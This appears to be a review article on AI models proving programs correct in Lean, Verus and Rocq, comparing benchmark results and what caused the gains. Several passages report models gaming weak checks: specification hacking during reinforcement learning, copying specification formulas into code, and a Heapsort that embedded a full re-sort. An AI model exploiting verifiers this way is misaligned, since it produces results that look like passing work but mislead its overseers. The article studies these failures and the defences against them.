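The simpler method, a sequential agent, achieved the best result, 74.1%. Splitting the work among several agents helped only Gemini 3 Pro, even though it allowed up to 1,024 model calls per task, compared with at most 512 for the sequential agent. The multi-agent system does seem to make better use of very large numbers of calls. In a test with GPT-5 on the CLEVER tasks, giving more calls to one copy of the system was better than starting a second copy until about 1,200 calls, compared with 22 for the sequential agent.

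Both methods combine a solver with Lean proofs, which probably accounts for much of the improvement over earlier results. Gloeckle and colleagues cite an independent test in which Claude Opus 4.5 proved 10% of VERINA in ordinary Lean with 16 rounds of repair. Their own approach reached 55% with 32 rounds. Part of the difference comes from the extra rounds, and part may come from the model's freedom to write code that is easy to prove correct.

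The 74.1% includes 12 tasks for which the agents proved that no program could meet the specification, so the system produced verified programs for about 68% of all tasks. But Gloeckle and colleagues were stricter than they had to be about what counts as a program. Many VERINA specifications contain a formula that already computes the answer, so a model can copy it into the program and the proof becomes trivial. In an early run, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks, often in this way. The rate fell to 51.9% after they added a second model to reject programs without real loops and updates. All the figures in the table include that check.

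Passing tests was much easier than proving programs correct. As the number of model calls grew, the share of problems with a program that passed its tests rose quickly towards 100%, while the share with a proof rose slowly and was still rising at the largest budgets tested.

Sorting algorithms were about the limit of what the system could do. Models verified insertion sort, selection sort and bubble sort, but failed on Heapsort, which arranges the array as a tree with the largest element at the top. Gloeckle and colleagues then divided Heapsort into three routines by hand and wrote a specification for each, with some help from a model. After that, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the proof using 357 agents and about 2,000 lines of Lean. The researchers divided Quicksort and Mergesort the same way, and for each algorithm the system verified two routines but failed on the hardest.

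In the first verified Heapsort, the model had put a complete selection sort inside the main routine. The specification for the routine that repairs the tree omitted the condition that elements outside the tree stay where they are, so the model could not prove that the sorted part of the array remained sorted. Sorting it again solved that problem, and the verifier correctly accepted the result. A person noticed the extra sort when reading the code. Once the specification included the missing condition, the system produced and verified a normal Heapsort.

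### Proving that a goal is false

When a prover fails, the goal may be hard or false, and more attempts will not show which. In Goedel-Code-Prover, a single false lemma could use up 128 rounds of repair and then make the whole proof fail, since the proof depends on every lemma. Trying random inputs first takes very little computation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, quickcheck found a false lemma in 46.4% of the runs on VERINA and in about a third of those on the other two benchmarks.

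Quickcheck, like any other test, can miss errors. A lemma that fails only on lists of negative numbers may well pass, just as the faulty largest-element program passes most random tests. The prover would then waste time trying to prove the lemma, but it could not end up with a false proof, because the kernel still checks everything.

Li and colleagues also ran quickcheck on the original goals and found counterexamples for 47 of the 427 tasks, 23 of them in VERINA. In these tasks the program does not meet its specification, so it cannot be proved to. The system therefore proved about 70% of the 380 tasks that might have been provable. A counterexample does not show whether the program or the specification is wrong. In CLEVER and ALGOVERI it could be either, because GPT-5.2 wrote the programs.

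WybeCoder needs a stronger kind of refutation, because its model may choose any program it likes. A counterexample to one program would only be a reason to write another. The agents therefore try to prove that every program must fail:

$$\exists x,\; P(x) \wedge \forall y,\; \neg Q(x, y)$$

In words, some permitted input x has no acceptable output y. For the largest-element specification without its precondition, the empty list is such an input. Gloeckle and colleagues did not tell the models which specifications were impossible, but three of the four leading models found the same 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 11. GPT-5 succeeded in 347 of 384 attempts on those 12 specifications, so this kind of error seems easy to detect once somebody looks for it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, whose recursive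 agents routinely try to prove either a statement or its negation.

Refutation exposes specifications that are too strong, but not those that are too weak. For example, the faulty largest-element program does meet the first half of its specification, so the claim that it does cannot be refuted. Weak specifications become a bigger problem when the verifier's result is used to train a model.

### Where provers learn to prove

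Models learn to write code from an enormous supply of existing code, but they have very few proofs about programs to learn from. Lean's mathematical library had more than two million lines by 2025, according to Yao, and textbooks and websites explain much of that mathematics in ordinary language. Li and colleagues argue that almost nobody has written comparable explanations of how to prove a program correct. They add that mathematical proofs are a poor substitute. Mathematicians share many concepts, but each program defines its own functions, and proofs about lists and machine integers need different tactics from proofs about real numbers.

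*Expert iteration* addresses the shortage by training the model on proofs it finds itself. The model attempts a large set of problems, the verifier discards the failures, and the developers train the model on the remaining proofs. The improved model then attempts the problems again and solves some that were previously too hard. Problems that the model never solves add no proofs to the training data. GPT-f used this method earlier in mathematics. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, as described by Tan, applies it to Verus and also turns failed attempts into examples of how to debug a proof.

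Training data can also come from stronger models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash split goals and prove lemmas for about 5,000 problems, then trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting 281,000 examples of splitting and 151,000 of proving. Much of the small model's ability therefore comes from larger models that were already fairly good at the task.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no example to copy. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. A verifier is an attractive scorer because it is automatic and hard to argue with. Both Tan and Li and colleagues used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares answers to the same problem. If the answers have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, answer i receives the weight

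$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose one of eight proofs passes and earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The successful proof gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about -0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it learns very little from hard problems at the beginning of training.

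Tan used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications, and held back another 265 for evaluation. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. An answer that compiled, verified and passed some checks for cheating earned a reward of 1, and one that got only part of the way earned 0.1. During training, the verified rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

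Much of that rise occurred because many specifications were too weak, and the model had learned to satisfy them without solving the problem. Tan calls this specification hacking. The reward measures the acceptance rate, so a model trained on it will raise that rate in whatever way is easiest. A program that starts with m := 0 would likewise earn the full reward under the half specification for the largest element, so training would not correct it.

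Tan then removed the problems with weak or exploitable specifications and let the model see the verifier's errors and try again during training. On this cleaner set, the verified rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different problems, so the drop from 58.1% to 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications. But the threefold improvement after filtering suggests that the model did learn something about writing verified programs.

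For Goedel-Code-Prover, reinforcement learning added much less. Li and colleagues rewarded the model with their score for splitting goals, which gives partial credit and so avoids the problem of groups where every answer fails. For proving lemmas, they kept training on successful proofs and used a stronger model whenever their own failed. With equal amounts of search, the whole stage raised the success rate on VERINA by 1.1 to 3.2 points, for example from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs. They could do only one training run, so even this small gain may partly be luck. Tan probably saw a much larger effect because Tan's model started almost from nothing, while theirs had already learned from hundreds of thousands of examples by stronger models.

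The other half of Tan's thesis improved the search without changing the model. His system for Lean recursively splits a task into subgoals, repairs failed proofs, and stops attempts that make no progress. It solved 69.2% of the tasks in a pilot set, compared with 46.2% for direct repair with the same model. These figures equal 9/13 and 6/13, so the pilot set may have been very small. On VERINA, splitting and repair solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

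## How far has the unproven share fallen for single functions, and why?

In May 2025, the best model that Ye and colleagues tested on VERINA proved 3.6% of the tasks in one attempt. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver had settled all 189. Both results cover only the proof step, where the prover is given a finished program and specification, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a model could have written either one.

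### From 4.9% to all 189 tasks

Two of the highest scores on VERINA come from companies reporting on their own products. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a run in which the prover Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and refuted another 23. Harmonic counts both, for a score of 96.8%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) claims 100% for its prover Aleph. Much lower scores also continued to appear. *Lean Refactor* (2026), a paper about shortening proofs, used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate VERINA proofs to work on and got them for only 14 tasks.

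| Date | Prover | Effort per task | Result on VERINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o4-mini (Ye and colleagues) | one attempt | 3.6% proved |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | not published | 84.7% proved, 12.2% refuted |
| 2026 | o3 (Ye and colleagues) | one attempt | 4.9% proved |
| 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover | 32 runs | 68.8% proved |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (*Lean Refactor*) | 16 attempts with error messages | 7.4% proved |
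| May 2026 | GPT-5.4, writing its own code (Yao) | 50 model calls | 96.3% proved |
| May 2026 | Aleph (Logical Intelligence) | not published | 100%, no split given |
| October 2026 | EasyProver with Fable 5 (Ganguly and colleagues) | one run with many agents | 100% proved or refuted, no split given |

Scores have not risen steadily over time. In 2025, o4-mini reached 22.2% with 64 rounds of repair, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with 16 attempts. So the setup probably matters a great deal, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts or repair rounds the model had.

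Counting refutations as successes makes sense for a prover, because showing that a statement is false also settles it. But a refuted task has no proof, so it stays in the unproven share. Unless the 23 statements that Harmonic refuted are changed, nobody can prove more than 166 of the 189, or 87.8%. Aristotle's 160 proofs were already close to that limit, and EasyProver cannot have exceeded it unless somebody had corrected the tasks in the meantime. On VERINA's proof task, the unproven share has therefore fallen from about 95% to perhaps 12%, and better provers can't reduce it further unless somebody repairs the programs or the specifications.

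One of the 23 is a function that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. The specification says that if two numbers are equally frequent, the one that appears first in the list comes first in the answer. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4,1,2,1,4] with k = 2, where 4 and 1 both appear twice. Harmonic describes this result once as a bug in the algorithm and once as an error in the postcondition. Either could be right. (Aristotle used a Lean command called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and trusts the answer, so this refutation depends on more than the kernel. For a five-element list that is a small worry, since anyone can run the program.)

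The 100% for Aleph is harder to assess. Logical Intelligence compares it with Harmonic's 96.8%, which suggests that it also includes refutations, but the company doesn't report the split between proofs and refutations, the budget or the method. In a press release a week later, Logical Intelligence (2026) repeated that the benchmark's authors had independently confirmed the score, but they seem to have made no public statement. The repository that Ye and colleagues maintain had no leaderboard or list of confirmed scores in March 2026, but that was two months before the claim. EasyProver's result at least makes 100% plausible.

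### Every theorem in VeriContest

On VeriContest, the unproven share fell over about five months. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark's 1,007 problems. They work at Asymptotic, which verifies Rust code for customers, and they tested their own system, Rust-Prover.

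Rust-Prover moves the task from Verus to Lean. It restates each Verus specification in its own notation, then translates the specification and the Rust program into Lean. Loops become recursive functions. Every arithmetic operation can return a failure, so a proof has to rule out overflow. The specification becomes a theorem of the form "for every permitted input, this check returns a result". The check returns an error if the postcondition is false, so the theorem is true only if the postcondition holds for every permitted input. The system puts postconditions that contain "every" or "some" into separate theorems, so some problems have more than one.

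A fixed sequence of tactics first tries each theorem. An agent then works on the theorems still unproved, with three hours and up to 40 official checks. It can also run Lean without limit on its own copies, where it does most of its revision. It may not change the program or the statement, and an accepted proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Opus 5.5 stayed far below its limits. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the slowest took 70 minutes. The first official check accepted 944 of the 1,325 proofs, and no theorem needed more than seven checks. The whole run took about 35 hours with three agents in parallel and cost $1,792. The theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues rated hardest took about three and a half times as long as the ones they rated easiest, but didn't need more checks.

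The agents could look at proofs already accepted for other theorems, which might have made the later ones easier. This access was not essential, because a second run proved every theorem with each one isolated in its own repository. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, tried every theorem first and proved 1,146. Opus 5.5 proved the other 179, starting from Luna's failed attempts.

The kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't need to trust the company about those, but they do have to trust that the restated theorems mean the same as the originals. For 658 of the 1,007 problems, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the restated specification on the benchmark's own tests, and it accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one. An agent reviewed the remaining 349 under a written protocol. It apparently went through 169 of these one by one, because their tests could not finish. For two groups totaling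 178 specifications, Serbanuta and colleagues mention only a sample of 20 from each. If those samples were the only checks, 138 specifications were not individually checked. The reviews found no wrong or weakened specification, but a sample can't support the abstract's claim that "none was wrong".

In 27 problems, Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite part of the code or specification before they could translate it. Most of these changes were small, such as storing text as bytes, but one replaced a floating-point square root with an integer one. They also ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust programs. All of these proofs still depend on the assumption that the translation is correct in general.

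Even with these reservations, Serbanuta and colleagues have shown that near-perfect proving is possible on VeriContest. But by the earlier estimate, GPT-5.5 with a perfect prover would still have left 44% of its outputs unproved, nearly all because of the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues did not test specification writing, because they started from expert-written specifications.

### EasyProver and a harder test set

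Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built EasyProver around Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, without training the model further. An agent can launch child agents to try another strategy or prove a lemma, and the children can launch their own. Each child starts with an empty memory and a private copy of the project. It may spend dozens of steps on a lemma and then return only the lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill the parent's memory. The parent reads each result as it arrives and decides which lines of work to continue.

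A separate tool tries many tactics on the same goal at once and reports only one that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the trials was about 30,000. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents in a single run, so one attempt by EasyProver is very different from one attempt by o3.

EasyProver also settled all 77 ALGOVERI tasks and 597 of 600 verification conditions from a benchmark called NTP4VC. With so little left to solve, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test set, AEGIS, in three steps:

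1. An agent writes Rust solutions to LeetCode problems. The pipeline translates them into Lean and keeps those that pass their tests and give the same outputs in both languages. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 survived.
2. Another agent reads each problem and its Lean program, and writes statements about the program. This produced 11,533 candidates.
3. A tool called Plausible can test statements on concrete inputs and discard those with a counterexample. EasyProver then tries to prove or refute the rest.

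For the published test, Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 statements about 1,257 programs. They left out statements that Plausible had already refuted and those the agent had deliberately written to be false. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement. It attempted 1,997, proved 1,054 and left 943 unresolved.

By these numbers, EasyProver refuted none of the statements. That is surprising, because a model wrote them, no expert checked them, and EasyProver had refuted nine of the 600 conditions in NTP4VC. Plausible may have caught nearly all the false ones, but it can't test every kind of statement and can miss rare counterexamples, so some of the 943 are probably false, though nobody knows how many. If a tenth of the sample were false, for example, EasyProver would have proved 1,054 of 1,800 true statements, or 58.6% instead of 52.7%.

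The success rate fell from 66.7% on LeetCode's easy problems to 37.6% on its hard ones. It varied even more by type of statement, from 84.1% for edge cases to 31.0% for explicit contracts.

Many of the statements cover only part of what the program should do. One program sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order, but the statement proved was only that it finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length. The proof still added 307 lines of Lean, because it had to follow six loops and show that every list access stayed within bounds. EasyProver could not prove in time that a merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error. The 52.7% counts proved statements, so a program it includes may still lack a proof that its answers are right.

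EasyProver left nearly half of these statements open, while Opus 5.5 proved everything in VeriContest, and the reason is not obvious. Both test sets use Rust solutions to competition problems, translated into Lean by the same tool. The time limit explains little, since nine in ten of Opus 5.5's proofs took less than nine minutes. The choice of statements is a likelier explanation. VeriContest contains only problems that Xie and colleagues had already proved, and AEGIS has no such filter. Some AEGIS statements also leave out the original problem's input limits, and without them a claim that a program never fails is false if a very large input makes a sum overflow. The models also differed, and Opus 5.5 had worked examples to learn from. Neither group ran its prover on the other's test set, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

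### What caused the gains

Between 2025 and 2026 the models improved, the budgets grew, and researchers gave the models better access to Lean. Most comparisons between an old score and a new one mix all of these. The following change fewer things at a time:

| Comparison | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 on sampled VeriContest theorems, medium effort (Serbanuta and colleagues) | model | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
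| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 in the 2025 setup, 423 Lean tasks (Yao) | model, with reasoning off for GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 in the 2025 setup and in an agent loop with ten calls (Yao) | reasoning, memory and library search | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in the agent loop, 10 and 50 calls (Yao) | budget | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Verus, first answer and up to ten (Serbanuta and colleagues) | error messages and further attempts | 18 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

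The cleanest test of how much a better model helps is the comparison between two versions of Haiku, a small model. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models the same ten theorems, of varying difficulty, at five levels of reasoning effort, keeping the instructions, time limit and number of checks the same. Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 of its attempts. The later version, Haiku 5.5, proved eight theorems at low effort and all ten from medium effort up. The larger current Claude and GPT models missed at most one theorem at any setting. GPT-6 Luna proved none at low or medium effort, but eight at each of the two highest settings.

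The test covered only ten theorems, all of which Opus 5.5 had already proved, so it cannot show where the current models fail. In a larger test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low effort proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 longest, although its instructions included lessons from the earlier run.

Yao's first comparison seems to contradict this. He repeated the 2025 experiment of Bursuc and colleagues with newer models on his 423 Lean tasks, which include all of VERINA. GPT-5.4 did hardly better than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet rose from 10.6% with version 4 to 14.7% with version 4.6, and several smaller models fell to zero.

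The main reason is probably that Yao's models had to answer without reasoning first. Bursuc and colleagues did not record a reasoning setting, so some of the older models may have had the advantage of reasoning. Yao suspects that companies have mostly improved how their models perform when they reason. If so, most of the progress would not show up in this comparison.

GPT-5.4's score more than doubled within ten model calls when Yao let it reason, keep its earlier attempts in memory and search Lean's library. He changed all three at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. More feedback from Lean was not the cause, because GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 proofs per task in its ten calls, while the old setup had allowed five.

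The increase from 10 to 50 calls isolates the effect of the budget better, because Yao let the same runs continue. The gain was largest on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, as used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of them within 10 calls, 20 within 20 and 42 within 30. Yao suggests that the model had kept to its first strategy for too long and succeeded once it tried another.

A larger budget helped weaker models much less. With the same 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate rose from 36.6% to 57.0%, and it gained only three solutions on the large-number tasks. The effect of a larger budget therefore depended on the strength of the model, and vice versa. GPT-5.4 solved about a quarter of the tasks without reasoning and with five attempts, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed on 43% with ten times as many calls.

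How the system organised the search mattered less than one might expect. Yao's tree searches were meant to keep a model from getting stuck on one strategy, but the best of them solved 88.2% with 50 calls, compared with 95.0% for the plain loop. His first design reached only 67.8%. Each new subagent started without the results of earlier library searches and spent much of its short budget repeating those searches. When new subagents inherited the full record of an earlier one, they searched less and submitted more.

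The rerun in Verus is the best evidence on verifier feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 VeriContest's original proof task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model had no tools, only the error messages from each failed answer. It solved 18 problems on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The improvement could come from the error messages or from having more attempts, and nobody ran ten independent attempts for comparison. But the median proof needed only two rounds, which suggests that many first answers were nearly right.

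The same rerun allows a rough comparison between models. The newer model, Opus 5.5, proved 36% of these problems, which were probably harder than average, on its first attempt, whereas GPT-5.5 had proved about 14% of the whole benchmark. Part of the rise on VeriContest therefore comes from a better model, and much of the rest comes from repeated checking.

Nobody can make such a division for EasyProver yet, because Ganguly and colleagues did not switch off parts of the system or run Fable 5 with Lean alone. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares agent programs on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, another Lean benchmark. Fable 5 solved 96 of them in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and all 100 with additional tools for proving. If VERINA is similar, EasyProver's elaborate system of agents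 may have been necessary only for the last few tasks.

A weaker or less suitable agent program can still lower a model's score a lot. With the same proving tools, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 100 tasks through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 67 through another agent, OpenCode. Adding Lean tools to OpenCode raised that to 70. A low score may therefore be due to the agent program, as perhaps with Claude Opus 4.6's 7.4% on VERINA.

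Training models specially for proofs explains the least of the fall. In scores that Ganguly and colleagues collected on VERINA, with 128 attempts each, specialised provers reached 15.9% to 24.3% and general models 10.6% to 19.6%. Agents built on general models later did far better than either. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a preliminary comparison on the correct parts of VERINA and CLEVER, a benchmark whose specifications the paper then audits. Agents based on Claude Code did best, with Aristotle close behind, and specialised models that write whole proofs did much worse. But general models may also have had a lot of training on Lean, and outsiders can't tell how much of their ability comes from it.

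### Specifications that give away the program

A high score is less impressive if the specification already contains the solution. Ye and colleagues tried to write VERINA's specifications so that a model could not simply turn them into code, but they did not always succeed. In one task where they failed, the goal is to find the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest increasing sequence you can get by deleting elements. The specification builds every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones, lists their lengths and requires the result to be the largest.

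A model could copy this calculation into the program and return the largest length. The proof would then be fairly easy. The program would be correct but too slow to use on all but short lists, because a list of 40 numbers has about a trillion subsequences.

This matters only when the model writes the program itself. GPT-5's score in WybeCoder fell from 75.1% to 51.9% after Gloeckle and colleagues began rejecting programs that copied the specification. Yao's models also wrote their own programs, and he rejected known cheats such as placeholders and new axioms, but he describes no check for copied specifications. His 96.3% on VERINA may therefore include some. That score also corresponds to 182 solved tasks, but WybeCoder's agents had proved that no program could meet the specifications of 12 tasks, which would leave at most 177. Gloeckle and colleagues had restated the tasks in Velvet, so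 the two sets of specifications may not be identical.

Harmonic, Serbanuta and colleagues, and Ganguly and colleagues all gave their provers fixed programs, so copying was impossible. A specification can still resemble the program so closely that the proof adds little. In one VeriContest problem, the program must return the digits of an integer in reverse order, or 0 if the reversed number is too large. It repeatedly takes the last digit of the input and appends it to the result. The restated specification defines the right answer by the same procedure, written recursively and with numbers that cannot overflow.

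Opus 5.5 still needed about 150 lines of Lean to prove that the program and its specification agree, and the proof rules out real errors such as an overflow. But if the specification's author had misunderstood the problem in the same way as the programmer, the proof would still have succeeded. The earlier definition of the largest element is better in this respect, because it describes the answer without computing it.

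### Answers in the training data

A model may also have had access to the answers, because the VERINA repository is public and includes the reference programs, specifications and proofs. But only 46 tasks have a reference proof, so reproducing those could explain at most 24 percentage points. Many of the easier tasks come from published Dafny programs, whose invariants would be a useful hint. Later systems may also have published further proofs.

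VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, and Opus 5.5 is newer. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that in the Verus rerun the model may have reproduced some of them from its training data. The jump from 14% to 36% on the first attempt could partly reflect this, so the rerun is weaker evidence of a better model.

Memorization is less likely to explain the Lean result because, according to Serbanuta and colleagues, no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before their run. Opus 5.5 could at most have remembered an invariant from a Verus proof, and it would still have had to express that invariant in Lean and prove that each pass of the loop preserves it. For the digit-reversing function, it arrived at essentially the same invariant as the published Verus proof, without access to that proof during the run. It may have remembered the invariant, but few others would work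 for a loop this simple.

AEGIS avoids most of this problem because its statements were new, although the LeetCode problems behind them were not. EasyProver scored lower on AEGIS, but this is not good evidence of whether it relied on memory elsewhere, because the AEGIS statements also differ in difficulty and some may be false. A fairer test would use new statements that somebody had already proved but not published.

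## Do the gains carry over to whole repositories?

Most software is a *repository*, a collection of files whose functions call one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small banking program as an example. One of its specifications requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. This involves three functions, which check that the account doesn't exist yet, create it, and read its balance. The proof therefore needs lemmas about how the program stores accounts, and those lemmas may be in another file.

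A larger banking program might also need an invariant that every function preserves, such as "the balances add up to the money the bank holds". If a programmer replaces the list of accounts with a faster data structure, any proof that relied on the list can fail, including proofs in files that nobody edited.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including compilers and cryptographic protocols. The average theorem relied, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, compared with three for a VERINA task.

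### 27 of 43 repositories

Vero is a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. Thirteen are translations of Dafny, Verus or Rocq projects that already had specifications. The other 30 come from Python libraries; a model drafted their specifications from the documentation and tests, and people reviewed them.

In proof-only mode, an agent receives finished code and has to prove every specification. In code-and-proof mode, it receives only the names and types of the functions and has to write the code too. The agent has 90 minutes per repository and can run Lean as it works. Ye and colleagues count a repository as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications, partly because the agent's own code might violate an unproved specification.

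| Model (Ye and colleagues) | Code and proof: repositories | Code and proof: specifications | Proof only: repositories | Proof only: specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort tested | 27 | 87.3% | 25 | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 59.5% | 10 | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 65.0% | 6 | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47.0% | 2 | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 at the higher effort completed 33 different repositories across the two modes. No model completed any of the other ten.

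### How many repositories should 87% complete?

The average repository has 63 specifications. If an agent had the same independent chance of proving each one, its chance of completing an average repository would be that chance to the power of 63:

$$0.99^{63} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad 0.80^{63} \approx 0.0000008$$

An agent that proved 99% of specifications would complete only about half of such repositories. One that proved 80% would complete fewer than one in a million, and one that matched GPT-5.5's 87.3% would complete about one in 5,000.

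The repositories range from 9 to 203 specifications, and small ones are easier to complete. But even given their actual sizes, GPT-5.5 would be expected to complete fewer than one of the 43 if its success on each specification were independent of its success on the others. It completed 27, slightly more than the 24 expected under the same assumption from an agent that proved 99% of specifications.

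The results Ye and colleagues give for each repository show that the failures cluster. GPT-5.5 left 343 specifications unproved in code-and-proof mode, and 327 of them were in the ten repositories that no model completed. Each of those ten had to contain at least one failure, but that doesn't explain why together they contained 95% of the total. In the other 33 repositories, GPT-5.5 proved 99.2% of the specifications. The failures clustered there too, because it completed 27 of those repositories, when only 21 would be expected if failures were independent.

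The 87.3% is therefore an average of two very different groups of repositories. GPT-5.5 proved almost everything in most of them but failed to prove large parts of the rest. Trying each failed proof a few more times would probably complete only a few more repositories, since only six of the 16 unfinished ones had five or fewer specifications left to prove.

### What the failed specifications have in common

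One of the ten repositories is a piggy bank, a small blockchain program that holds money until its owner "smashes" it. All four models proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications in both modes and failed on the other six. Each of the 17 describes a single call, such as the rule that only the owner can smash the bank. The other six cover whole histories of calls. One of them requires the balance recorded in the program to equal the balance on the blockchain whenever no payments are pending.

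To prove this, a model has to find an invariant that is true at the start and that every possible call preserves, and none of the models found one. Such an invariant is like a loop invariant for a loop that may call any of the program's functions on each pass.

GPT-5.5 did find such statements elsewhere. One repository manages deposits using a Merkle tree, a data structure that summarises a long list in a single short value. The agent had to prove that adding a batch of deposits has the same effect as adding them one at a time. Simple induction on the batch fails because each step relies on the tree still being valid and several of its settings being unchanged. GPT-5.5 solved this by proving five facts together. Its code-and-proof solution for the repository had 99 helper lemmas and 6,052 lines of proof. In an earlier round of testing, seven of the 79 specifications had remained unproved.

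Helper lemmas made up most of the proof in nearly every completed repository. Ye and colleagues counted 82 completed runs across all models and modes. In the median run, more than 70% of the proof lines were in lemmas the agent had invented, and in 80 of the 82 runs at least two specifications used the same lemma. Other agents failed more often on specifications for which GPT-5.5 had needed a longer chain of lemmas. In code-and-proof mode, they proved 83.9% of the specifications for which it had needed no helper lemma, but only 50.6% of those for which it had needed a chain of four or more.

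Specifications that mentioned another module failed hardly more often than others in the same repository. The failure rate was 14.9 percentage points higher when a specification used one of the repository's own helper definitions, and 11.7 points higher when it called the same function repeatedly. The main difficulty therefore seems to be reasoning about unfamiliar definitions and repeated changes, which can also arise within a single file.

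Some failures had other causes. About a third of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications failed because the project did not compile. In a repository for Base58, a way of writing data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 failed on 28 of 53 specifications because Ye and colleagues do not accept proofs that use `native_decide`, which relies on more than the kernel. No model proved any of the 82 specifications in a repository about real numbers, which is odd because at least one model proved some specifications in every other repository. The real-number repository accounts for almost a quarter of GPT-5.5's failures, so a problem with its setup could noticeably affect the total.

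### When the agent writes the code

When GPT-5.5 wrote its own code, it completed eight repositories that it had not completed with the code it was given, but it failed on six that it had completed with the given code. Writing its own code helps an agent if it chooses code that is easy to prove correct.

One library assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about, and every model proved 12 of its 19 specifications. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four models instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and picks the one with the lowest cost, and they proved all 19. The program is correct, but with 20 workers it would have to try more than two quintillion assignments. Similarly, GPT-5.5 replaced binary search in a sorted-list library with a scan from the start of the list, and proved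 all 49 specifications, up from 24. Ye and colleagues' specifications did not cover speed, so both repositories count among the 27, although neither program could replace the original library.

Writing the code also gives an agent more ways to fail. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications in a data-compression repository when it had the finished code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions in one file empty, so the project no longer compiled and every specification in the repository counted as failed.

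The agents also rarely revised their code. In an algebra library, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function and then needed to prove that it always agrees with the version in the specifications. It attempted this proof in 16 files. Ye and colleagues point out that it could have rewritten its function to match the specifications' version, which would have made the proof trivial. WybeCoder's search allows such revisions.

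### Every lemma in the core of Iris

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, report a very different result for Iris, a framework in Rocq for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris proof can take an expert days. They removed the human proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, one at a time, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. Their system, Aria, gives the model an ordinary coding agent and lets it choose its own strategy. If Rocq rejects a proof, Aria sends the model the error and the open goal, up to 30 times.

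Opus 4.7 proved every lemma, whereas a model with a 99% chance of proving each one would have failed on about 43. It proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and none needed more than 28 retries. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a project that verifies parts of Rust's standard library, such as locks and shared pointers, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier provers had proved barely one in eight.

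But each task was a single lemma whose statement an expert had already written. The rest of the file and its libraries stayed in place, including the lemmas that the human proof relied on. The experts who built Iris had spent years choosing definitions and dividing the theory into thousands of provable steps. Kan and colleagues did not test whether a model could do that work.

The model had no internet access during the run, but it may also have memorized the human proofs in training, since they have been public for years. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, its proofs differ from the originals. This is weak evidence against memorization, since a model can reproduce the idea of a memorized proof but write it out differently.

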